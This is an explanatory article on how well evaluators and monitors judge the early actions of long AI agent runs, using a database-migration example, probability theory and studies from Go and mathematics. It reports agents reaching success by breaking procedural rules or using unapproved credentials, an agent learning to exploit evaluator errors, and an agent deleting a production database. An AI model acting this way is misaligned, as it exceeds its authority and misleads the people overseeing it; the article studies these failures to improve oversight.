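# Why the first actions of a long AI agent run are the hardest to judge

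## Agents, outcomes and the models that judge them

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that works through a task in steps. It takes an action with a tool, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Long tasks cost a lot and often fail, so researchers train other models to judge an agent's actions before anyone knows the outcome. These judgements may be least reliable at the start of a task, when they would help most.

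For example, a coding agent might have to move a company's customer database to a new server, a job of 100 steps. At step 4 it makes a backup by copying the database's files while customers are still placing orders. It logs in with a credential that has write access, so it can change and delete data. At step 60 it deletes the old tables. At step 95 it runs the tests on the new server, and if they pass, the job counts as done. Step 4 is a set-up action, an early action that fixes conditions for the rest of the job. It determines what the agent can destroy at step 60 and what anyone could recover afterwards.

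Jobs of this length are common. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how agents learn from delayed rewards, puts typical agent tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes agents that use a computer through its screen and keyboard for hundreds of steps.

A *run*, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of actions and results. A *prefix* is the task description plus the part of the run that has happened so far, and $h_3$ is the prefix that ends after step 3. The *outcome* is the final verdict on the run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. An LLM's policy assigns probabilities to possible actions, so the same agent can act differently when given the same prefix twice.

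### Value, action value and advantage

The *value* of a prefix is the probability that the run succeeds if a named policy continues it from there:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \Pr(\text{outcome} = 1 \mid h, \pi).$$

Suppose we rewind the migration to the end of step 3 and let the agent finish it 1,000 times, and 700 attempts pass the tests. Then $V(h_3)$ is about 0.70. Researchers approximate value this way, with far fewer attempts, and call the resulting success rate a *Monte Carlo label*. For agents, this takes a lot of computation because every attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment and dozens more steps. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls the method impractical for long coding runs.

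The *action value* $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$ is the same probability once the agent has committed to action $a$. Suppose the policy has two options at step 4 and takes each half the time. The first is the live file copy with the write credential, which has an action value of 0.76. The second is a slower, consistent export with a read-only credential, which has an action value of 0.64 because the agent must later ask a person for more access and sometimes gets stuck there. The average of the two action values is the value of the prefix, 0.70. An action's *advantage* is its action value minus the value of the prefix, $A = Q - V$, which is +0.06 for the live copy and −0.06 for the export.

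An action value also averages over whatever the environment might return. Suppose the copy command finishes without error nine times in ten, leaving a value of 0.80, and throws an error one time in ten, leaving 0.40. The average is again 0.76. An evaluator that scores the action before the result arrives is therefore estimating a different quantity from one that scores it afterwards, and both can be right even if their scores differ.

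All of these numbers depend on the agent's policy. A more careful agent that restores the backup on a spare machine before deleting anything might have a value of 0.85 from the same $h_3$. An evaluator's accuracy can therefore degrade as the agent drifts away from the one whose runs trained it, so Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, keeps each newly trained agent close to that earlier one. Yao and colleagues also report that learned scores for coding prefixes are sensitive to changes in the agent or in the software that connects it to its tools.

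### Five kinds of evaluator

An evaluator is any model that scores a step, a prefix or a run. Names for evaluators are inconsistent in the literature. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in a footnote to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that some researchers use "process reward model" for a model that checks whether a step is right, and others use it for a model that forecasts the final result. The definitions below use a separate term for each.

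| Evaluator | Input | Training | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | A finished run | Finished runs with their verdicts | Probability that this run succeeded |
| Correctness model | The task and the steps up to the one in question | Labels that mark the first wrong step | Probability that the step is right in itself |
| Value model, or critic | A prefix | Eventual outcomes of runs | Probability that the run will succeed under the training policy |
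| LLM judge | Whatever the prompt contains | None specific to judging | Whatever the prompt asks for |
| Online failure monitor | The prefix, again after every step | Prefixes with targets taken from final verdicts | Risk of failure, with an alarm above a threshold |

SWE-RM, which Yao and colleagues use as a comparison, is an outcome model for coding agents. It classifies a run as solved or unsolved without running the hidden tests. People sometimes apply such models to unfinished work. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) warns that the scores are then too pessimistic, because a later mistake can hide that the earlier steps were sound. This is a defect if the score is meant to judge the step itself, but a forecast of the run's outcome should account for likely later mistakes.

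Correctness models come from mathematics. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. After the first error, the correctness of single steps is no longer well defined, so the label applies to the prefix, meaning all the steps so far, and a prefix that has gone wrong stays wrong however it continues. This definition suits a proof better than it suits the migration, where the agent could notice the bad backup at step 10 and make a good one.

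Choudhury's evaluator is a value model. Choudhury tested it in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent has at most 30 actions to do a household chore, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent played each task many times, and Choudhury labeled each action with the average result of the runs that passed through it. Other value models learn partly from their own estimates for later steps, a method called temporal-difference learning.

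*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the choice between a correctness label and a value label matters. The researchers labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions to mathematics problems in two ways. For the value labels, known as Monte Carlo labels, they continued the solution eight times from each step and counted the right answers. For the correctness labels, they asked an LLM whether each step was correct. They also trained a model on about 264,000 solutions that people had checked. When the trained models picked the best of eight finished solutions, the Monte Carlo labels gave the highest average accuracy, at 65.9%, against 65.3% for the LLM's labels and 64.9% for the human ones, but these gaps are too small to support a conclusion. When the models had to find the first wrong step, the order reversed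 and the gaps were large. The model trained on human labels scored 56.5 on a combined accuracy measure (F1), against 46.5 with the LLM's labels and 40.1 with the Monte Carlo labels. A solver can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or a wrong answer from a right one, so the success rate after a step is a noisy guide to whether the step was correct.

How to interpret an LLM judge's verdict depends on the context in its prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the basic judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, which takes an item $x$ and a fixed context $C$ and returns a verdict. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge of a step receives only what the agent had at that step. Other studies give the judge the complete transcript. A judge that has read about the failed tests at step 95 may well identify step 4 as the cause, but its accuracy in hindsight doesn't show what anyone could have known at step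 4.

An online failure monitor has to forecast whether a run will fail and decide when to raise an alarm. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, train a monitor that estimates, after every step, the probability that the run fails within the next $H$ steps. Setting $H = 3$ targets imminent failure, and $H = \infty$ targets any eventual failure. The alarm goes off when the estimate first reaches a threshold, which they set using successful runs, aiming for false alarms on 10% of them. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) describes the trade-off as a choice at every turn between alerting now and waiting for more evidence, which leaves less time to use it.

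### Three questions about step 4

People who ask whether an early action was good may be asking whether the step is correct, whether the run will succeed, or whether the action is acceptable whatever the outcome.

Step 4 of the migration is technically incorrect, because files copied while orders come in may capture different moments, and the backup may not restore. The run will probably succeed anyway. The tests at step 95 check the new server and not the backup, and the write credential saves the agent a delay later, so the action value is 0.76, higher than for the proper export. If the company had approved read-only access for the backup and nobody had agreed to anything more, the action is unacceptable even if the tests pass. Under that approval, a consistent export made with the same write credential would have been technically correct but still unauthorised.

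A perfect value model would therefore give a higher score to the live copy with the write credential. Its forecast would be correct, but the outcome it forecasts doesn't include the quality of the backup or the limits on access. In a related point about training, Zhang warns researchers not to combine predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one number called "credit".

Real agents often reach a successful outcome by an unacceptable route. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models in 47 simulated worlds built from real cases in which an advocate helps a patient to get care. Software checked every action for permission and evidence as it happened, with no LLM involved in the grading. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a permission it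 needed, most often the patient's consent.

Other counts vary widely and clearly depend on which rules each study checks. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found violations in 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with an LLM judge doing much of the grading. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, though one very common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which often doesn't affect the result. Huang and colleagues checked only five rules for retail tasks and confirmed violations in 21 of 265 successful runs. The BABA-Bench figure is the most useful for the migration example because it comes from mechanical checks and many of its violations are missing permissions.

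### The claim, and why early judgement matters

The claim to test is that evaluators judge the first actions of a long run less accurately than the last ones, because more of what decides the outcome has yet to happen.

Stated this way, the explanation applies most directly to whether the run will succeed. At step 4, 96 steps remain, and even a perfect forecast of 0.76 will differ from the outcome, which must be either 0 or 1. Probability theory makes this argument precise. The other two questions can be answered before step 95. A test restore would expose the bad backup within minutes, and a list of approved permissions would show whether the agent was allowed to use the credential before it did so. If early judgements of correctness are also poor, distance from the outcome can't be the whole reason, unless the evaluator learned "correctness" from outcomes.

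An operator who can tell early that a run will fail can save money by stopping it and starting another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one system that cut steps by 13–26%, and another that cut the text its agents generated and processed by 14.6–20.4% while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs. Stopping sooner would save more per run, but it means relying on earlier forecasts.

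Early judgements also shape what agents learn. Zhang notes that if training uses only the final outcome, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it. Scoring each step should fix this if the scores are accurate, but when they aren't, the agent learns to exploit the errors. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the evaluator's scores kept rising during training while the agent's actual success rate fell from 82% to 70%.

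An early mistake may also go unnoticed until a person has little time left to step in. In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. By his own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he had put both projects under one configuration to save a few dollars a month, against the agent's advice. He had also left behind, on an old computer, the file in which the infrastructure tool Terraform records what exists. Without that file the agent began creating duplicates of everything, until Grigorev noticed and stopped it. During the clean-up he supplied the old file, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent then proposed a single command to destroy what Terraform had created, which seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The old file listed the live course platform,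 and the command deleted its database along with the automatic snapshots. Amazon restored the data about a day later. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to the small set-up mistake on the new laptop. Much of the set-up was Grigorev's own doing, so the case is poor evidence about how well agents choose their first actions. But it does show that a final command can be hard to judge on its own, since Grigorev could have seen the danger only by checking which file the agent had loaded several actions earlier.

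## What probability theory says about judging an unfinished run

Even a perfect forecast at step 4 leaves a gap between the forecast and the outcome. Probability theory describes how that gap shrinks, on average, over a run. The same mathematics limits how much a typical action can change the chance of success, which affects how many trial continuations researchers need to tell a good action from a bad one.

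### The error that no evaluator can remove

Let $V_t$ be the value of the prefix $h_t$, so that $V_0$ is the agent's chance of success before it has done anything, and let $Y$ be the outcome. If an evaluator reads $h_t$ and forecasts success with probability $f$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)^2 \mid h_t\right] = V_t(1-V_t) + (f-V_t)^2.$$

The term $(f-V_t)^2$ measures the evaluator's own mistake, which better training can shrink. The term $V_t(1-V_t)$ is the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability $V_t$. It is called the *irreducible error* because it remains even when the forecast is perfect. It is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely, falls to 0.09 when $V_t$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and is zero once the result is certain.

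To see how this error changes over a run, start with the value itself. In the migration, the value of $h_3$, 0.70, is the average of the values of the two possible actions. The same holds at every step, as long as the policy stays fixed. The present value is the average of the values that could come next:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1} \mid h_t] = V_t.$$

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*. The value rises on some runs and falls on others, but the expected change is always zero because $V_t$ already averages over everything that could follow. An accurate value model's mean score should therefore equal the agent's success rate at both step 4 and step 95, provided the mean includes all runs and uses the actual outcome as the score for any run that has already finished.

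Because $V_{t+1}$ has mean $V_t$, the mean of its square is $V_t^2$ plus its variance. Substituting this into the irreducible error at the next step gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(1-V_{t+1}) \mid h_t\right] = V_t(1-V_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2 \mid h_t\right].$$

The last term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The expected irreducible error falls at each step by exactly the expected squared change in value, and stays level only if the step can't change the value. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove the same result for anyone who updates beliefs rationally, whatever process generates the evidence. They also prove versions for other measures of uncertainty, including entropy, so the result doesn't depend on using squared error.

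The irreducible error falls steadily when averaged over all runs, but it can rise within a single run. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who wins an election only by getting through three weeks without a gaffe. If each week has an even chance of a gaffe, the forecast of a win starts at 1/8 and, as long as no gaffe occurs, climbs to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Along that path the irreducible error rises from 0.11 to 0.19 to 0.25 before it drops to zero. Averaged over all campaigns, including those already lost, it falls from 0.11 to 0.09 to 0.06 to zero.

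The same can happen with agents on hard tasks. If most bad runs end early, the runs that reach step 60 may be the ones whose outcome is still uncertain. A researcher who measures error at step 60 only on those runs could find it higher than at step 4, and this would not contradict the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the evaluator keeps what it has read. If it sees only the last 20 steps, then by step 95 it can no longer see the backup command from step 4. Its best possible forecast could then be worse than its best at step 10.

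### How much a typical step can matter

The irreducible error starts at $V_0(1-V_0)$ and ends at zero, since the outcome is then known. The expected squared changes along the way must account for all of it. For a run of $T$ steps,

$$V_0(1-V_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\right].$$

The longer a run is, the less each step changes the chance of success, on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and takes 100 steps. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 at the start, so the squared changes in the chance of success average 0.0025 per step. The root-mean-square change is therefore 0.05, or five percentage points. In a 10-step run with the same success rate, it would be about 16 points.

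Not all of that change comes from the agent's choices. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, splits each squared change into a part that comes from the choice of action and a part that comes from the environment's response:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2 \mid h_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}(h_t,a)^2 \mid h_t\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-Q^{\pi}(h_t,a))^2 \mid h_t\right].$$

This split is standard. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also uses it to study how to infer goals from demonstrations. The second part is zero when a model writes out a mathematical solution, because no environment responds, but an agent that uses tools faces both parts.

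In the migration, the two actions at step 4 have advantages of +0.06 and −0.06, so the choice between them contributes 0.0036 to the variance. After the live copy, the command's result moves the value to 0.80 nine times in ten and to 0.40 otherwise. If the export always returns the same result, the environment contributes 0.0072, averaged over the two actions. The total is 0.0108, about 5% of the 0.21 variance remaining at $h_3$. That is five times what the step would contribute if all 97 remaining steps contributed equally, but two-thirds of it comes from luck in the environment's response. Comparing the value before the step with the value after the result therefore partly measures luck. Li points out that researchers have to repeat the same action several times from the same prefix to separate the effect of the choice from luck.

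The five-point figure is also an average over steps, and some steps may move the value far more than others. Li uses the term *critical fork* for a prefix at which the choice of action contributes more than some threshold, and expects the variance to be concentrated at such forks. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) estimated the advantage of each step in a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and found this pattern, with most steps having little or no advantage. If four steps of the 100-step run shared all the variance equally, each would move the value by about 0.25.

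Advantage is also limited as a way to judge set-up actions because it compares an action with what the agent usually does. Li proves that the size of an action's advantage can't exceed one minus the probability that the agent takes it. Suppose an agent chooses the live copy 95% of the time, the live copy always leads to failure, and the export always leads to success. The value is then 0.05 and the live copy's advantage is only −0.05, so the choice can look almost neutral until someone samples the export. The export's advantage is +0.95, but the agent tries it only once in 20 attempts.

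The identity also makes it possible to test an evaluator without knowing the true values. If the scores are accurate forecasts, their squared changes over a run must add up, on average, to the starting variance. If the scores for the 100-step agent had an independent random error of 0.05 at each step, the expected total would be about 0.75 instead of 0.25, even though the errors are no bigger than a typical change in the true value.

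Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Prices in a large sports betting market came close to passing the test. A later paper, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The paper didn't study agents, but a person who reads a long run step by step receives mostly weak evidence, so the same tendency would be a reason to distrust a reviewer's early swings of opinion.

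### How many continuations a comparison needs

Researchers don't have the true values, so they often estimate them with Monte Carlo labels. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, note that the number of successes in $N$ continuations follows a binomial distribution. The label is therefore right on average, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{V}) = \frac{V(1-V)}{N}.$$

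The numerator is the irreducible error again. Labels are noisiest where the outcome is most open, which on average means early in the run.

The number of continuations varies a lot between studies. Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine per step during training, and 256 to compute a reference value for checking other estimates. Li, Huang and colleagues used 16 per prefix in the training data for *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026). They trained their evaluator on the number of successful continuations, rather than treating the success rate as an exact target, so that it could also estimate how reliable its own score was. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much a sentence of reasoning affects the answer by comparing 100 continuations with the sentence to 100 without it.

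The table shows the standard error of a label for 8, 16, 100 and 256 continuations when the value is 0.5. The last column shows the chance that the better of two actions gets the higher label, with ties broken by a coin toss. The two actions have values of 0.525 and 0.475, a gap of 0.05, which matches the typical change in the 100-step run.

| Continuations per action | Standard error of a label | Chance that the better action ranks first |
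|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 58% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 76% |
| 256 | 0.03 | 87% |

With eight continuations, the ranking is only a little better than a coin toss. Researchers would need about 1,570 continuations of each action to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the gap were twice as large, at 0.55 against 0.45, they would need about 390 of each.

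Better analysis of the same results won't help much. Sun and colleagues prove that the plain success rate has the lowest variance of any estimator that is right on average and uses only those $N$ results. A better estimate requires accepting some bias or using other information. *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator* (2009) describes a case where different runs pass through a shared state, so the estimate for one state can use runs that never visited that state. Agent prefixes almost never match exactly, because each records everything that has happened, so sharing runs this way would require treating similar prefixes as the same. Sun and colleagues instead combine the label of a step with the label of the step after it.

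Suppose that at step 95 the agent must choose between an action worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1. Running eight continuations of each ranks the better one first more than 99.9% of the time. Each continuation takes only five more steps, so the comparison takes 80 steps in total. At step 4, where the choice is between actions worth 0.525 and 0.475, each continuation takes 96 more steps, and running 1,570 continuations of each action takes about 300,000 steps.

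Most of this contrast comes from the sizes of the gaps, 0.8 and 0.05, and nothing in the identity puts the large gaps late. If the changes were spread evenly, step 95 would also have a root-mean-square change of 0.05. The distance to the end does, however, always affect the price of each continuation. Suppose researchers want eight continuations from every step of a 100-step run, and every continuation goes on to step 100. They need

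$$8 \times (99 + 98 + \dots + 1 + 0) = 39{,}600$$

further steps, nearly 400 complete runs' worth, to label one run. The first ten labels take 19% of that and the last ten take less than 1%. A team that spends the same amount of computing on every label will therefore have far fewer continuations behind its early ones.

Judging an earlier action takes more compute per continuation, and it can also take more continuations. Li analyses a task that fails if any step is wrong. If the agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, only 0.7% of continuations succeed even after the right action at step 4. By Li's formula, it takes about 55,000 continuations from that step for the measured advantage of the right action to be as large as its sampling noise, compared with about 120 at step 95. Real agents can often correct a mistake, which makes the growth less steep. But sampling still works badly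 at the start of a long task that the agent rarely completes, because almost every label is zero whichever action came first.

### The value depends on who continues

All of this assumes a fixed policy. Suppose that at step 4 of the migration an agent makes the consistent export with a read-only credential. An agent that knows how to request more access, and can work on something else while it waits, might succeed 90% of the time. One that keeps retrying the blocked command might succeed 40% of the time. The same action after the same prefix would then have a value of 0.9 under the first policy and 0.4 under the second.

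If an evaluator learned from equal numbers of runs by both agents, and the prefix didn't show which agent was acting, its best forecast would be 0.65, which is off by 0.25 for each agent. Which action is better can also depend on the agent. If the live copy is worth 0.7 whichever agent continues, the export is the better choice only for the first agent.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, define the success probability of a partial solution for a specific model, because that probability depends on the model and on how people run it. They point out that existing evaluators receive neither as input. In their tests on mathematics problems, evaluators tended to overestimate the chance of success, most clearly for weaker models and harder problems.

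The best measurements for agents come from Ganz, Nacson and colleagues' *The Handoff Tax* (2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues on which tests decide whether a fix works. One model began each task, and at one of seven switch points another model took over with the full transcript and the edited files. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the switch points. The tasks are the same within each row but differ between rows.

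| Model pair (weaker / stronger) | Run begun by | Solved if the weaker model continues | Solved if the stronger model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.7 | Weaker | 60.7% | 69.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.7 | Stronger | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna / Sol | Weaker | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna / Sol | Stronger | 81.0% | 85.8% |

Changing the model that continues the run shifts the success rate by 5 to 10 points. This is much less than the gap between 0.9 and 0.4 in the example, but it's an average over hundreds of tasks, and the shift for a single prefix may be larger.

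The experiment also measured how much a weaker model's early work hurt the stronger model that took over. The stronger Claude model solved 79.2% of the tasks in the "weaker" rows when it worked alone from the start, and the stronger GPT model solved 83.7%. Taking over from the weaker model lowered those rates by 10 and 16 points. When Ganz and colleagues deleted the transcript at the switch and kept only the edited files, the rates recovered to 72.4% and 79.7%. In the GPT pair, then, most of the damage came from what the weaker model had left in the transcript, and an evaluator that inspected only the files would have missed it.

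How much it matters which model continues a run depends on how much work is left. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the written reasoning of stronger models into ten segments and gave growing portions of it to four weaker models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the weaker models scored almost the same when they had to answer at once, mostly because they became right only after the answer had appeared in the text. When they could continue reasoning, they usually needed less of the text to reach the right answer, and in one example problem the amount needed varied by model. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge, the models' scores differed before they had read any of the reasoning and converged only near its end. Policies have the most room to differ after an early prefix and none after an agent's last step, when the outcome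 is known and the value is the same for every policy.

Some researchers choose the continuing policy deliberately. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends computing advantages under a separate "prover" policy instead of the policy in training. In Li's example, if an agent fails from almost everywhere, its own continuations make every early action look equally hopeless, while those of a somewhat more capable agent could distinguish the better ones. The resulting score measures whether an action would help the prover rather than the agent in training.

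### Hard to forecast, easy to rank

By the theorem about irreducible error, the best possible evaluator's forecasts of the outcome can't get worse as a run proceeds, given a fixed policy and averaging over all runs. Actual evaluators add their own mistakes, and these can grow during the run, as Kazemnejad and colleagues measured in one value model for mathematics. The theorem doesn't imply that early *actions* are harder to rank than late ones, because the difficulty of ranking depends on how far apart the values of the available actions are, while the difficulty of forecasting depends on how close the value is to 0 or 1.

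If an agent succeeds in 1% of its runs, the outcome of a run is easy to forecast from the start. Always predicting a 1% chance of success gives an expected squared error of about 0.01. But the agent's early actions may be extremely hard to rank, because nearly all continuations fail.

In the opposite case, suppose an agent must choose at step 1 which of two database copies to migrate. One is intact and the other is corrupt, and the agent picks each half the time. Nothing it does later can change the result. Before step 1 the value is 0.5 and the irreducible error is at its maximum of 0.25. After step 1 the value is either 1 or 0 and stays there for the other 99 steps. The variance identity then has a single term, $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and every later action has an advantage of zero. The first action decides the whole result, yet it is easy to judge by sampling, because one 99-step continuation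 from each choice is enough to rank the two correctly.

Less extreme versions of this seem to occur in practice. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first step of a long piece of model reasoning has the greatest impact on the conclusion, though a step can change the conclusion without changing the chance that it is right. Kazemnejad and colleagues show a solution in which only one early step is critical, and after it the model always finishes correctly. An evaluator that reads the transcript without running any continuations may still miss such a step. In the database example, if the two copies have similar names and the agent never inspects them, the evaluator can't tell from the text which choice was right, even though running a single continuation from each would settle it.

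## Measured error by position in games and mathematical reasoning

The best possible forecast becomes more accurate, on average, as a run proceeds, but a trained evaluator's forecasts can become less accurate. Researchers check for this by plotting the evaluator's error against position in the run. Board games and mathematics problems suit these measurements because researchers can easily return to an earlier point and continue from it many times.

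### AlphaGo's value network

AlphaGo, the program that beat the European Go champion in 2015, used a value network to predict the winner from a board position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this network on positions from games between human experts. The researchers compared each prediction with the actual result and plotted the mean squared error against the number of moves already played, from the opening to beyond move 285. For comparison, they played each position to the end 100 times with each of four policies for choosing moves, and used each policy's average result as a prediction.

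The network's error was largest in the opening and fell as the game went on. Its estimates were consistently more accurate than those from playing the game out with a fast, simple policy. They were nearly as accurate as those from play-outs by AlphaGo's strongest policy and took 15,000 times less computation.

This curve fits the claim that early judgements are worse, but it shows little about the network's own mistakes. Each prediction is compared with the result of a single game, so the measured error includes the irreducible error, and even a perfect network's error would fall as the game went on. The network was also trained on games that AlphaGo's policy played against itself but tested on games between people, so the policy changed between training and testing.

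Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete human games, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. (They coded results as +1 and −1, so these figures aren't comparable with errors on a scale from 0 to 1.) Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network could memorise who won each game instead of learning to judge positions. They then generated 30 million positions, each from a separate game, and trained it on those. Its error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The usual way of training value models for LLMs resembles the approach that failed, since every prefix of a solution gets the same target, the final outcome.

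Even within Go, how error changes over a game depends on what is being predicted. The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) predicted expert moves less accurately in the middle game than in the opening or as the board filled up. Opening moves follow familiar patterns, so they are easy to predict even when the winner is still hard to predict. Similarly, an agent's first steps may look normal to an evaluator that can't yet tell whether the run will succeed.

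### A value network that got worse along the way

Kazemnejad and colleagues removed the irreducible error from the comparison by using an estimate of the true value as the reference. They made this estimate by running 256 continuations from each step of a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. They then tested the value network that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains alongside the model, and a Monte Carlo estimate from a few separate continuations. They plotted the mean absolute error of each against relative position, so the third of ten steps counts as 0.3.

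The Monte Carlo estimates became more accurate as the solution advanced, while the value network became less accurate. The Monte Carlo estimates improved without any learning, because they are less noisy once the outcome is nearly settled.

Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value network relies on memorised training data at early steps, which resemble that data, and fails to generalise to later steps, which are more varied. This is plausible because the model attempted each problem 64 times during training. A separate experiment also makes it plausible. When they made the model's choices more random, and its solutions therefore more varied, training with Monte Carlo estimates went faster, but training with the value network didn't benefit and broke down at the highest randomness setting. However, that experiment measured training progress rather than the value network's error at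 each position, so the memorisation explanation remains a hypothesis.

There is a simpler explanation that their data don't exclude. Suppose an evaluator ignores the solution entirely and always forecasts the average success rate, $p$. Against actual outcomes, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$ at every position. Against the true value, its error is the variance of $V_t$ across runs, and the two are related by

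$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}\left[V_t(1-V_t)\right] + \operatorname{Var}(V_t).$$

The first term on the right is the average irreducible error, which falls over a run, so the second term, the evaluator's squared error against the true value, has to rise. With $p = 0.5$, if the irreducible error falls from 0.20 to 0.02, the second term grows from 0.05 to 0.23, although the forecast never changed. Absolute error also grows. A value network that picks up too little from the solution would therefore have larger errors late than early, even if it had memorised nothing. The network in this study often rated nearly hopeless prefixes as good and good ones as hopeless, which fits this explanation as well as memorisation.

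The network also ranked actions badly. In one test, it scored five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix. For most of training, it gave its highest score to the step with the highest reference value only slightly more often than the 20% expected from random guessing, while the Monte Carlo estimates picked the best step with high accuracy.

Yet the network was well trained by a standard check. Its *explained variance*, the share of the variation in value that its scores captured, was between 0.7 and 0.9. Both results can be true because most of that variation may be between problems, so a network that has learned to recognise hard problems can have a high explained variance and still be useless for choosing the next step in any of them. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) notes that absolute values reflect the difficulty of the problem and the state of the prefix, and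 so compares only candidates that continue the same prefix.

### Correctness models early, value models late

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a correctness model and a value model on PRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether an evaluator can detect wrong steps in a solution. The correctness model was more accurate in the early steps, and the value model was more accurate in the later ones. The plot of accuracy by step number leaves out step 1 and everything after step 15, so it doesn't show how either model performs on the first step.

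The comparison suits the correctness model, because it was built to identify wrong steps. A value model finds a wrong step only if the step lowers the chance of success. If solvers usually recovered from early errors but not from late ones, even a perfect value model would miss more of the early ones, which would explain the result.

The available measurements suggest instead that early errors should be somewhat easier for a value model to detect than later ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), early errors in a model's written reasoning carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, middle errors in 27.4%, and late errors in 22.5%. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached its answer without relying on the faulty step.

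Noisy training data is a more likely cause. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists less accurate labels for early steps as a known weakness of Monte Carlo labelling. Chen and colleagues used only eight continuations per step for their main value labels. The correctness model's trouble with later steps may instead come from having more to check, since a late step can depend on many earlier ones.

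Their remedy was a single model, BiRM, with one output for each question. Its score for a solution up to step $t$ is

$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t),$$

where $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the estimated probability of reaching the right answer, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the forecast. The form comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left. On PRMBench, the combined model detected errors better than either of the others at every stage plotted.

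The researchers also used the scores to choose among finished solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and pools of 128, 256 and 512 solutions. The value model is Math-Shepherd, which learns from Monte Carlo labels.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority vote | Correctness model | Value model | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
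| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1 | 59.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 46.4 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

The gain over the better single model is between 1.1 and 2.6 points. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each model and each problem set, from 1.0 to 3.5, so some of the gain may come from that tuning. Choosing among finished solutions also doesn't test early judgement. Beam search comes closer, because it scores partial solutions after every step and continues only the best ones. With 100 samples per step, Llama3.1-8B solved 46.1% of one set of 500 competition problems when BiRM guided the search, compared with 42.3% for the correctness model and 41.1% for a model trained only on final outcomes.

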